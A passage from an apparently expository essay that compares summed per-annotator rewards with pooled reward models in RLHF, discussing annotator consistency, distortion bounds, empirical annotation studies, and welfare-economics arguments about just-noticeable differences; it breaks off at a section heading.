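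Removing annotators one at a time can miss a group whose combined rewards decide the ranking. Suppose three annotators each pick A 95% of the time and four each pick B 75% of the time. A leads by 4.44 in summed reward, and still leads by at least 1.49 whichever annotator we remove. The developer can find such cases by giving everyone's reward the same spread, adding the rewards again and counting how many rankings change. In this example, B would then win four to three.

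### One pooled model, or one vote each

For a single pair, the standard pooled reward model instead matches the overall frequency of choices. Dong and colleagues define this frequency as the average of the annotators' choice probabilities, which in the running example is (95% + 25% + 25%) / 3 = 48.3% for A. The pooled reward is therefore 0.07 higher for B than for A. A majority vote of annotators also picks B, by two to one.

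Pooling also gives more consistent annotators more influence, but only up to a limit, because influence depends on how far a person's choice rate lies from 50%. Annotator 1's rate is 45 percentage points from 50% in favor of A, and the other two are each 25 points away in favor of B, so annotator 1 has 1.8 times the influence of either. Under summing the ratio is 2.7. Even if annotator 1 picked A every time, the average rate for A would only reach 50%, which is a tie.

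The table shows how much one annotator influences a single pair, relative to an annotator who picks their preferred response 75% of the time.

| Rate of choosing the preferred response | Summed rewards | Pooled reward model | One vote per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.68 | 1.80 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 1.96 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 2.00 | 1 |

Below 75%, summing and pooling treat people almost identically. Above it, influence under summing keeps growing, while under pooling it levels off at 2.

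The pooling figures assume that every annotator labels the same number of pairs. If annotator 1 supplied half of the comparisons and the other two a quarter each, A would be preferred in 60% of the pooled comparisons and would win. Pooling therefore also weights annotators in a way nobody chose, by how many labels each one provides.

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the answers to each pair with a single majority label before fitting the reward. The effect of noise on that label depends on how many answers they collect. With one answer from each of the three annotators, the majority label favours A 42% of the time. With many answers from each, in equal numbers, it almost always favours B, because the annotators choose A less than half the time overall. If the developer instead counts each annotator's majority answer as one vote, the size of each annotator's majority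 no longer matters.

### More than two responses

With many responses, a pooled reward usually can't match the average choice rate on every pair. It matches each response's overall win rate instead. If D(z) is the chance that z appears as the opponent and P(y over z) is the average choice rate across annotators, the best pooled reward satisfies

Σ_z D(z) σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ_z D(z) P(y over z)

The right-hand side is the probability that y beats a randomly drawn opponent. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so responses with higher win rates get higher rewards. This ranking follows the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method that ranks candidates by how they do on average against the others. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score. After training, the ratio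 of each response's probability to its probability under the base model follows the same order.

A response's win rate is an average over annotators, so in a large group no one person can change it much. But the ranking of two responses depends on what else is in the set. Suppose we add a response C to the running example. All three annotators pick A over C 95% of the time. Annotator 1 finds B and C equally good, while annotators 2 and 3 pick B over C 98% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, A wins 72% of its comparisons and B wins 67%. The pooled model now ranks A above B, even though no annotator's preference between A and B has changed.

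Near-copies of C would add to the effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce such copies by giving the same answer in slightly different words. With the summed reward, however, adding C leaves A's lead over B at exactly 0.75, as long as the Bradley–Terry model fits each annotator.

Pooled choices can also form a cycle, which no single reward can fit. In an example from Dong and colleagues, pooled choices favor response A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one. This can happen when three nearly noiseless annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB.

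Summing rewards always produces a ranking without cycles, but annotator consistency may break the tie. If each annotator in the cycle has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, and all have b = 1, every response has a summed reward of 3. If the annotator with the order ABC has b = 3 instead, the totals are 7 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, which matches that annotator's own ranking. The pooled model also moves towards this ranking, with win rates of 56% for A, 50% for B and 44% for C.

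### How pooling weights decisive people

Aouad and colleagues work out what the pooled fit does when a reward model scores responses from their features. They describe each user by a utility vector, a list of how much the user values each feature. A user with a longer vector makes more decisive choices. If the differences between responses' features follow a standard normal distribution, the pooled reward points in the direction of

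Σ w_i v_i

where v_i is user i's vector and w_i is the average of P(1 − P) over the comparisons, with P the user's probability of picking the first response. P(1 − P) is the variance of a single choice. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the user is tossing a coin and falls towards zero as they become certain, so the pooled fit gives decisive users smaller weights.

A smaller weight needn't mean less influence, because it multiplies a longer vector.

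| Length of the user's vector | Weight in the pooled fit | Weight times length | Contribution when summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 8 |

The weight goes to zero, but the contribution rises and levels off at 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Very decisive users therefore keep their influence under pooling, and they all have nearly the same amount. Someone four times as decisive as another person has about 1.8 times the influence under pooling and four times the influence under summing.

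This can turn the pooled reward away from the average utility vector. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, half of users have the vector (2, −1) and half have (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), which gives weight only to the first feature. The pooled fit also rewards the second feature, so its direction is 13 degrees away from the average, towards the less decisive half of the users.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that standard training gives strong preferences too little influence. Their alternative, the sign estimator, selects the reward that disagrees with the fewest choices, regardless of how confidently it predicts each one. They prove that it finds the direction of the average utility vector if people's vectors are symmetric around that average, meaning that every departure from the average is as common as its opposite. Under this condition, the pool picks a response more than half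 the time exactly when that response has higher average utility, so matching the majority on every pair is enough to find the direction.

Without symmetry, the response most users prefer can differ from the one with the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues describe a population where 70% of users have a utility of 1 for a response, relative to an alternative, and the other 30% have a utility of −4. The average is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so summing rejects the response. But the first group picks it 73% of the time and the second 2%, so it wins 52% of all choices. Pooling therefore accepts it, and so would the sign estimator, since accepting it contradicts fewer choices than rejecting it. The running example has the same structure, with one strongly decisive person against two others.

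Now suppose the two groups have equal amounts at stake and the 30% are simply four times as consistent. With gaps of 1 and −1, average utility is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the response should win. For exactly the same choices, pooling now gives the right result and summing gives the wrong one.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, selected from language-model "digital twins" based on long interviews with members of a US survey panel. For 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer one response to the other. They fitted a utility vector to each persona's probabilities and treated the average of these vectors as the truth. They then simulated choices and compared how well different methods recovered this average.

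Standard pooled training produced a reward 63 degrees away from the average vector, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. The sign estimator reduced this error to 41 degrees, and reduced the share of pairs on which the reward disagreed with average utility from about 12% to 8%. When Aouad and colleagues increased the differences between personas, both methods did worse, but the sign estimator still did better than standard training. They also sorted users into groups and fitted a reward to each. Using two groups worked better than standard training, but using three or five worked less well than using two, and the sign estimator did better than all of them.

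An error of 41 degrees is still considerable. The "true" utility vectors used for comparison are themselves rewards fitted to choice probabilities, with everyone's consistency set to the same value, so their average is an average of fitted rewards. A persona for whom GPT-4o-mini gave probabilities near 50% gets a short vector and counts for little, whether that persona cares little or GPT-4o-mini could not confidently predict their preferences. The experiment therefore measures how closely pooled data can reproduce the result of summing, and gives no evidence that decisive people deserve the extra weight.

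*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also treats the average reward as the best target for a single model serving different types of user, and finds that reaching it requires information about who made each choice. With full feedback from every type, a developer can learn the best policy for this target, but the average still gives more weight to people who choose more consistently.

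### How much average utility a rule can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how badly a training method can do when people disagree. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a method with a distortion of 3 may achieve only a third of the possible average utility. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same consistency parameter β.

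If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

d(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited people. At β = 3, where someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 95% of the time, d is 1.66. At β = 10 it is 5.0.

The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Take β = 3 and suppose that 14% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 86% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A member of the minority picks a over another response 95% of the time, and a member of the majority picks it 43% of the time. These rates average to 50% on every pair, so the pooled data don't distinguish a from the other responses. Yet a's average utility is 0.14, compared with 0.086 for each alternative. Weakening the majority's preference and shrinking the minority to match raises the ratio of these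 averages up to 1.66.

With no KL constraint, standard pooled training picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is above d(β) and at most d(β) squared, which puts it between 1.66 and 2.75 at β = 3. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of comparisons against those of any rival policy. Its distortion is exactly d(β), which is the best possible guarantee, and it keeps this guarantee under a KL constraint.

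The constraint can make standard training much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in β. Suppose β = 5 and there are three responses. 97% of people value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 3% value only b, at 1. If nearly all comparisons are against c, a wins about 3.2% of its comparisons and b wins about 3.6%, because the 3% strongly prefer it. The pooled reward then ranks b above a, although a has an average utility of 0.19 and b only 0.03. This does no harm if the model can write c, but if the base model almost never writes c and the penalty keeps it that way, training pushes the model towards b. Gölz and colleagues also show that distortion can be unlimited, even at a fixed β, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

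These results seem to favour separate rewards. Gölz and colleagues note that if we could observe a person make each comparison many times, we could recover their utilities up to a constant and then choose the best response, with a distortion of 1. With a common β, summing ranks responses by average utility.

The guarantee weakens when annotators have different consistency parameters. Suppose every b_i lies between b_min and b_max. The response that wins the sum has a weighted total, Σ b_i u_i, at least as large as the best response's. The winner's weighted total is at most b_max times its true total utility, and the best response's weighted total is at least b_min times its true total utility. So the distortion of summing is at most b_max / b_min.

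Summing can come arbitrarily close to this limit. If one person is ten times as consistent as another and values their favourite response at just over 0.1, while the other values theirs at 1, summing picks the first person's favourite, even though it is worth only about a tenth as much in total. In the running example, if all three annotators have equal amounts at stake, the largest consistency parameter is 2.7 times the smallest. So even with unlimited data, summing can guarantee a group with that range of consistency only about 37% of the best achievable average utility.

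## Which annotators turn out to be consistent

Summing favours consistent annotators, so who benefits depends on which annotators are consistent and what they want. Research on AI annotation only partly answers this. Many studies measure agreement between people, but only a few have the same person judge the same thing twice.

### Consistent raters of harm are stricter

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were.

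Some ratings are erratic. One PRISM participant scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues compare annotators using an inconsistency ratio. They calculate the variance of an annotator's ratings of at least five prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divide it by the variance they would expect from an equally large random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes, while a ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

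Most annotators average below 1. Their averages vary continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, so removing a few careless ones would not make the rest equally consistent. The topic also matters more than the annotator. In a statistical model of the PluriHarms ratios, differences between themes account for about half of the unexplained variance and differences between annotators for about a tenth.

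This ratio differs from the consistency parameter b. If someone's ratings all became twice as far apart, both variances would quadruple and the ratio would stay the same. The ratio is also higher for someone who distinguishes teasing a cat from torturing it than for someone who gives every prompt about cruelty the same score.

More consistent annotators tended to be stricter. Annotators with ratios below the median rated content 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and their mean rating was −0.65. If the same pattern held for pairwise choices, summing would favour cautious responses more than an equal-weight total would. The stricter annotators are not necessarily more careful, since someone who gives 100 to everything that mentions weapons will have both a low ratio and a high average.

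Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority verdict on whether each of 150 prompts was harmful. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different label than panels drawn from everyone for 17 prompts, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half did so for 11 prompts, and the 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts. Panels from a random half of the annotators would probably change some labels too.

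### Asking the same person twice

Repeated comparisons are closer to what b measures. If someone picks their preferred response with probability p each time, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If we treat all pairs as equally hard, we can solve this for p and convert it into a reward gap.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same response 68% of the time, which corresponds to a choice rate of 80%. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, one annotator judged 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time.

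| Repeated comparisons | Same choice both times | Implied choice rate | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, all pairs | 68.0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| Pairs first judged "much better" | 73.9% | 85% | 1.70 |
| Pairs first judged "slightly better" | 58.6% | 71% | 0.88 |
| *WorldJen*, one annotator | 89.7% | 95% | 2.85 |

The video annotator's implied gap is about twice that of the ten people judging text. But the tasks differ, and the ten people could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. The gap for "much better" pairs is also about twice the gap for "slightly better" pairs. This is some evidence that larger fitted rewards reflect stronger preferences, at least when the same people judge different pairs, but it doesn't show whether a person with larger rewards cares more than someone else.

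The seven *WorldJen* annotators agreed with one another on only 66.9% of pairs. If all seven had the same tastes and were as consistent as the one who repeated the task, they would have agreed on about 90%. The others must have been less consistent or had different tastes, but we can't tell which because only one person repeated the task.

### Fits for individual annotators

Another approach is to check how well each person's choices fit a ranking inferred from those choices. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five evaluators compared texts written to counter a claim, and each evaluator's choices matched their own ranking 83% to 89% of the time. Measured in log-odds, the most consistent evaluator was about 1.3 times as consistent as the least.

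That ratio is a rough guide at best, because a ranking fitted to so few choices will match many of them by chance. Each evaluator made 170 comparisons among 130 texts for each claim, so a typical text appeared in fewer than three. In 11 of 45 tests, the evaluators' choices did not fit their own rankings significantly better than random answers would have.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, fitted a consistency parameter for each of 42 Chatbot Arena voters who had cast at least 50 votes. This improved predictions of their votes only slightly, from 0.750 to 0.758 on a standard measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model assumes that everyone shares one ranking of the chatbots, so a high value means a person's votes match the overall ranking. A voter with firm but unusual tastes would get a low or even negative value.

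The same problem arises in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025), which estimates the probability that a rater makes an informed judgement instead of guessing, as in the model of lapses. The correlation between this estimate and a rater's agreement with the final ranking was 0.72 among 62 people who compared images without first passing a screening test, and 0.55 among 50 screened raters. Some unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. The model treats such a rater as guessing, even if they steadily prefer what others dislike. A Bradley–Terry model fitted separately to a rater with those steady preferences would give them a large reward in the opposite direction.

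If some annotators are guessing, their b is zero, so the ratio between the most and least consistent annotators has no upper limit. Comparing, say, the 90th and 10th percentiles would be more informative. The model's settings also affect the range. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), for example, fits a separate slope for each clinician who annotated its mental healthcare questions, but bounds the slopes so that contradictory answers cannot push them to extremes.

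### Age, education and wealth

Liu, Lu and Sun come close to measuring effective weight by social group in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025). They turned PRISM scores into 42,306 pairwise choices and fitted one shared reward, with a consistency parameter that depends on the annotator's traits.

Estimated consistency rises with age. Compared with a baseline group, it is 0.19 higher at ages 35–44, 0.25 higher at 45–54 and 0.28 higher at 55–64. It is also 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, 0.16 higher for people in the United States, 0.05 higher for men and only 0.01 higher for people fluent in English. These are additions to b on an arbitrary scale, so we can't tell from them how many times as much weight one group would have as another. The confidence intervals are very narrow, but they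 are calculated as if all the choices were independent, although each participant made about 28 on average.

The shared reward is a more serious limitation. Suppose everyone in a group picks their preferred response 95% of the time, but one person in five prefers the response the shared reward ranks lower. The group then picks the higher-ranked response 77% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.21 instead of 2.94. The group looks less than half as consistent as its members, only because some of them have different tastes. Summing separate rewards would not reduce those members' weight in this way.

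Other analyses find almost no link with social traits. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological information explained little or none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio in both datasets. *PEBS* estimates how strongly each of 1,394 PRISM participants' scores respond to a shared reward. Age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency had no clear relationship with this response, though gender explained less than 2% of the variation in people's baseline scores. But neither analysis measures choice noise, and none of these studies measures the effective weight of a social group in a sum of separate rewards.

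Even if consistency were unrelated to demographics, it could still be related to what people want, as with the strict raters in PluriHarms. A developer who checked only whether men and women, or old and young people, had equal weight would miss this.

Evidence from outside AI annotation suggests larger social differences. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman gave 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel 25 decisions each. In each decision, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. The researchers scored each person's consistency by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every contradiction between that person's choices. A score of 1 means that no shrinking is needed, and the average was 0.88.

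Men, younger people, and people with more education and income scored higher. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. If annotators followed the same pattern, summing their rewards would give extra weight to people who are better off. But Liu, Lu and Sun found the opposite age difference, which is a reason not to apply these results to annotation. The score also measures something different from b, since someone who always puts equal amounts in both accounts gets a perfect 1, whether or not they thought about their choices.

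Results from surveys about travel and consumer choices are mixed on whether people become less consistent as they answer more questions. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the Logit Scaling Approach to Test for Rank-Order and Fatigue Effects in Stated Preference Data*, found that unexplained variance rose as people completed more comparisons. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not Bored Yet*, looked at several surveys and found no clear decline in consistency. These surveys also come from outside AI annotation, where reading two long responses may be more tiring.

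### Consistent without being careful

Consistency is an unreliable sign of effort. Random clicking lowers consistency (b), but so does careful thought about a difficult choice, and some careless annotators are very consistent. Some researchers still treat consistency as a sign of effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), for instance, includes a Bradley–Terry model in which the consistency parameter represents an annotator's commitment. At 0 the annotator answers at random, and at 1 they follow the standard model.

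An annotator whose rule is to pick the longer answer can work quickly and will make the same choice if the pair comes up again. Length is also easy for a reward model to learn, whereas the choices of someone who weighs accuracy against tone are harder to predict. If the first annotator follows the rule 98% of the time, their reward gap is 3.89. If the second picks their preferred response 60% of the time, theirs is 0.41. When the rewards are summed, the first annotator outweighs nine people like the second.

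Reasoning errors can be consistent too. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the example of Linda, whose description suggests she is politically active. Most people say she is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller, which is impossible. Someone who makes this mistake every time looks perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues add that an annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something broader. Repeating the comparison would not reveal either problem.

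An annotator can also pass the task to a language model, which may give nearly the same answer each time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tests two language-model judges separately for self-consistency and for agreement with human raters. Many human annotators may use the same model, and its preference can then outweigh the majority's. Suppose 20 out of 100 annotators use a model that picks A 99% of the time, while the other 80 each pick B 75% of the time. The 20 add 91.9 to A's lead and the 80 subtract 87.9, so A wins even though four-fifths of the annotators prefer B.

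### Gaining weight by never wavering

When rewards are summed, annotators can gain influence by always picking the response they usually prefer, which exaggerates their preference without reversing it. With half a choice added to each side, picking B in all of 100 comparisons instead of 75 raises the reward gap from 1.09 to 5.30. Questions with known answers wouldn't catch these annotators, because neither choice is wrong when the disagreement is about taste. Repeating the comparisons would make them look more reliable.

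If all three annotators in the running example did this over 100 comparisons, each would have a gap of 5.30, and B would win by two to one. On a single pair with equal numbers of labels, summing would then be equivalent to a majority vote. Annotators who keep answering honestly while others exaggerate lose influence.

*am-ELO* suggests that platforms could reward annotators in proportion to their fitted parameters. Since those parameters measure agreement with the overall ranking, such rewards would give voters more reason to guess what the majority wants. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for household and social robots, instead asks every participant to judge the same 20 scenarios twice and uses the agreement between their two sets of answers as their weight.

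### The annotator who is torn

A thoughtful annotator might hesitate between a blunt but complete answer and a kinder one that leaves something out. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses. Going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among annotators who disagreed with each other. Rereading also takes extra effort, but it was more common among those who agreed. Some pairs may be harder to judge, so this doesn't show that certain people always hesitate.

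If the advantages of the two answers nearly cancel, the annotator loses little whichever one wins, and a small reward gap is appropriate. But even if one answer is clearly better for that person overall, they can choose inconsistently because the two are hard to compare. This shrinks their fitted reward gap, so their preference counts for less in the sum than that of someone who looks only at length.

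Letting people say they are unsure does not necessarily solve this. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of visual quality, individual annotators declared between 0% and 25.7% of pairs to be ties, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. How a developer treats ties affects each person's weight. Suppose annotator 2 is unsure in a fifth of comparisons and would split those evenly if forced to choose. Counting each tie as half a choice for each response leaves their reward gap at 1.10. Discarding the ties raises it to 1.47, because only the comparisons they felt sure about remain.

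## The argument that finer discrimination should count for more

Some economists would defend the extra weight that summing gives to consistent annotators. Their argument goes back to *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), in which Francis Edgeworth proposed adding up different people's pleasures in units of the smallest increase a person can notice: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." By this measure, if replacing B with A gives one person five such increments and takes three from another, A is better overall. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that Edgeworth offered this rule as "a first principle incapable of proof". Two later derivations try to support it with assumptions that are easier to accept.

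### Semiorders

Both derivations start from people's limited ability to tell similar things apart. In a typical experiment, someone holds two weights and judges which is heavier. If the weights are nearly equal, the person is right about half the time, and they are right more often as the difference grows. The just noticeable difference (JND) is the difference at which they are right with a set probability, usually 75%.

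In 1956 Duncan Luce applied this idea to preferences. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a coffee drinker is indifferent between n grains and n + 1 grains, whatever n is. If indifference carried over from each cup to the next, the drinker would be indifferent between no sugar and ten spoonfuls. Luce's alternative was the semiorder, in which a person prefers x to y only when

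u(x) − u(y) > δ

where δ is the person's JND, measured in utility. With δ = 1 and three cups worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the person has no preference between the first and second or between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first.

Economics textbooks treat utility as a ranking, so any function that puts the options in the same order is equally good. A semiorder narrows the choice of function much more. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) point out that all utility functions representing the same choices with the same δ must agree on the number of JND steps between any two options. Only differences within a single step remain arbitrary. Multiplying a person's u and δ by the same number changes nothing, so we can set everyone's δ to 1. It then makes sense to say that one person prefers A by two JNDs and another prefers B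 by one. Argenziano and Gilboa add that this comparison doesn't by itself settle which option society should choose.

Supporters of this argument think that weighting by just-noticeable differences (JNDs) matches common moral judgements. A disabled driver notices every step between the car park and the office, while a healthy colleague may climb the same steps without noticing them, so the reserved space should go to the disabled driver. A dollar buys a starving person a very noticeable amount of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day would probably not notice one dollar more. This supports taxing the rich at higher rates.

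### Two derivations of the sum

The first derivation, in *Bentham or Bergson?* (Ng, 1975), rests on an assumption called Weak Majority Preference. Under this assumption, for an even number of people, A is better for society than B if at least half of them prefer A and nobody prefers B. The others may be slightly worse off under A, provided the loss is too small for them to notice. If we make the gains smaller and the losses larger until both are exactly at the limit of what people notice, society should be indifferent between A and B. We can call this smallest noticeable amount one unit.

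Society is indifferent to each of two changes affecting four people. The first gives persons 1 and 2 one unit each and takes one unit each from persons 3 and 4. The second gives persons 1 and 3 one unit each and takes one unit each from persons 2 and 4. Together they leave person 1 two units better off, person 4 two units worse off, and persons 2 and 3 where they started. Since we could have picked any two people, a unit gained by anyone makes up for a unit lost by anyone else, and only the total matters.

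Argenziano and Gilboa object that Weak Majority Preference counts people, so it nearly assumes the addition it is supposed to justify. Ng replied in 2024 that most voting methods count people too. The objection still has some force, because whenever the assumption applies to an even number of people, at least half of them gain more than one JND each and the rest lose at most one each, so the total must rise.

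Argenziano and Gilboa use a different assumption, which they call Consistency (unrelated to how consistently an annotator chooses). In their model, each person has a private bundle of goods, and society's preferences form a semiorder too. Consistency means that when only one person's bundle changes, society prefers the change if and only if that person does. The "if" part is hard to dispute, because nobody else is affected. The argument depends more on the "only if" part, which requires society to treat two bundles as equally good when the person can't tell them apart.

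From this they prove that society's utility u_0 is a weighted sum:

u_0(x) = c + Σ (δ_0 / δ_i) u_i(x_i)

Here x_i is person i's bundle, δ_i is that person's JND, δ_0 is society's JND and c is a constant. The formula holds on any grid of allocations where each person's utilities differ by whole numbers of JNDs. In the theorem, a person's weight is therefore the inverse of their JND, so people who notice smaller differences count for more. The abstract instead describes the weights as "proportional" to the JNDs, which would favour the least discriminating people. The abstract of an earlier version, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016), correctly gives the inverse.

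The main idea of the proof is that raising any one person's utility by exactly one JND must bring society exactly to its own threshold, however well off the others are. Each such step therefore adds the same amount, δ_0, to society's utility, and repeated steps produce the sum. Without the "only if" part, society could give some people extra weight or combine utilities by a formula other than a sum.

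Argenziano and Gilboa call their result weighted utilitarianism, and Ng calls his 1975 result unweighted, but Ng's 2024 reply shows that the two coincide. If people's utilities come in different units, dividing each by that person's JND, δ_i, puts them all in the same unit, and 1/δ_i looks like a weight. If we measure everyone's utility in JNDs from the start, the weights are all 1. A developer who sums fitted rewards could likewise describe the procedure as counting every JND equally or as weighting annotators by their consistency.

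### Summed rewards as a count of JNDs

Fitted rewards already measure utility in JNDs, apart from a factor that is the same for everyone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotator i picks the better response 75% of the time when b_i times the utility gap equals ln 3. Their JND in utility is therefore

δ_i = ln 3 / b_i

Substituting b_i = ln 3 / δ_i into r_i = b_i u_i and adding up gives

Σ r_i(x) = ln 3 × Σ u_i(x) / δ_i + constant

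One JND is therefore ln 3, or about 1.10 units of fitted reward, for every annotator. The sum on the right is the same as in Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem, except that a shared response replaces the private bundles.

In the running example, annotator 1's reward gap of 2.94 is 2.68 JNDs in favour of A. Annotators 2 and 3 each prefer B by exactly one JND, so A leads by 0.68 JNDs overall. If Edgeworth was right, summing gives the correct answer here even though two of the three annotators prefer B. We also don't need to know whether annotator 1 has more at stake or chooses with less noise, because only the ratio of utility gap to JND counts.

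The 75% threshold is a convention, and under Bradley–Terry changing it doesn't affect the ranking. Raising it to 90% doubles one JND to ln 9, or 2.20, which halves everyone's count. If some annotators lapse, the counts no longer all change by the same factor. An annotator who answers 10% of items at random needs a 14% larger utility gap to reach 75% than an otherwise identical annotator who doesn't lapse, and a 29% larger gap to reach 90%. The lapsing annotator's relative weight would be 0.88 at the 75% threshold and 0.78 at the 90% threshold, and no single sum satisfies Consistency at both.

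The theorem also supports A less strongly than the summed reward does. In Argenziano and Gilboa's model, society has its own threshold of one JND, and A's lead is only 0.68, so society has no preference between A and B. But a developer who trains hard enough on the summed reward gets a model that almost always writes A. Argenziano and Gilboa offer another version in which society can act on any lead, however small, but it requires the extra assumption that society doesn't care who receives a gain of one JND. That assumption is close to Edgeworth's unproved principle.

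Differences smaller than a JND still count towards the total. An annotator who picks B 55% of the time prefers it by 0.18 JNDs, so fifteen such annotators outweigh annotator 1. The economists also disagree about these small differences. Argenziano and Gilboa object that Weak Majority Preference lets society take a cent from someone who won't notice and give it to someone who will, which they find deceptive. Ng answers that the same transfer raises their own sum, since the recipient gains a whole JND and the giver loses less than one. Ng is right about a single transfer, but if many people each give up a cent, their unnoticed losses can add up to more than the recipient gains, which lowers the sum.

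### Whether JNDs are equally valuable

The derivation gives the summed reward a clear meaning, but Edgeworth's principle also requires every JND to count equally. The economist Kenneth Arrow rejected this kind of counting. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, quotes a 1951 passage in which Arrow compares utility with temperature. Arrow thinks it is meaningless to ask whether warming from 0° to 1° is as intense as warming from 100° to 101°, and equally meaningless to compare gains in utility at different levels of well-being.

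Pearce agrees about temperature but contrasts it with guests arriving at a party, where five more people are the same increase whether twenty or forty have already come. Pearce suggests that whether we should treat increments as equal depends on the purpose. For predicting choices, JNDs are equal increments, like guests, because each one triples the odds of picking the better response. Well-being could follow another scale. If someone's satisfaction were the square of the number of JNDs above some starting point, the first JND would add 1 unit and the fourth would add 7, but the person would still make the same choices.

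Research on perception gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Under Weber's law, from 1834, the just-noticeable difference (JND) grows in proportion to the stimulus, so someone who can just tell 100 grams from 110 can just tell 1,000 grams from 1,100. Gustav Fechner proposed that felt intensity rises with the logarithm of the stimulus, which makes every JND feel equally large. In a footnote to their 2016 paper, Argenziano and Gilboa accept that a later rule, Stevens's power law, describes felt intensity better. If felt intensity grows with the square root of the stimulus, for example, a JND feels ten times as large when the stimulus is 100 times as strong. Counting JNDs can then mismeasure felt differences even for one person. This evidence is about sensations, though, and satisfaction with a chatbot's answers may behave differently.

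Another objection comes from Amartya Sen, whom Pearce quotes on voting methods such as the Borda rule. These methods treat the gap between two options as larger when a voter ranks more options between them. Sen was not entirely convinced, because many options can fit into a small interval, and a large interval may happen to contain none. JNDs avoid the second problem, since the number of JNDs between A and B doesn't depend on what other responses exist. The first problem remains if the steps are small. A typographer might distinguish a dozen grades of quality between two page layouts and find even the worst only mildly annoying. Someone with poor eyesight might notice only that one layout is readable and the other isn't.

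In an example from Pearce, four of five kindergarten children prefer option x, which gives each of them a choice of 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness and will get treatment only under option y. Pearce uses this case to argue that people's rankings leave out much of what matters, but choice frequencies could leave it out too. A child who can count might pick 1,001 toys every time, just as the fifth child would pick the treatment every time. If each child makes 100 such choices and half a choice is added to both sides, every child has a fitted gap of 5.30, or 4.8 JNDs, and the summed rewards favor the toys by four to one.

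A defender of JNDs could answer that a child actually playing would never notice the extra toy. That seems right, but it means that only choices based on what people experience, not on numbers or descriptions, are suitable for counting JNDs.

### The wine connoisseur

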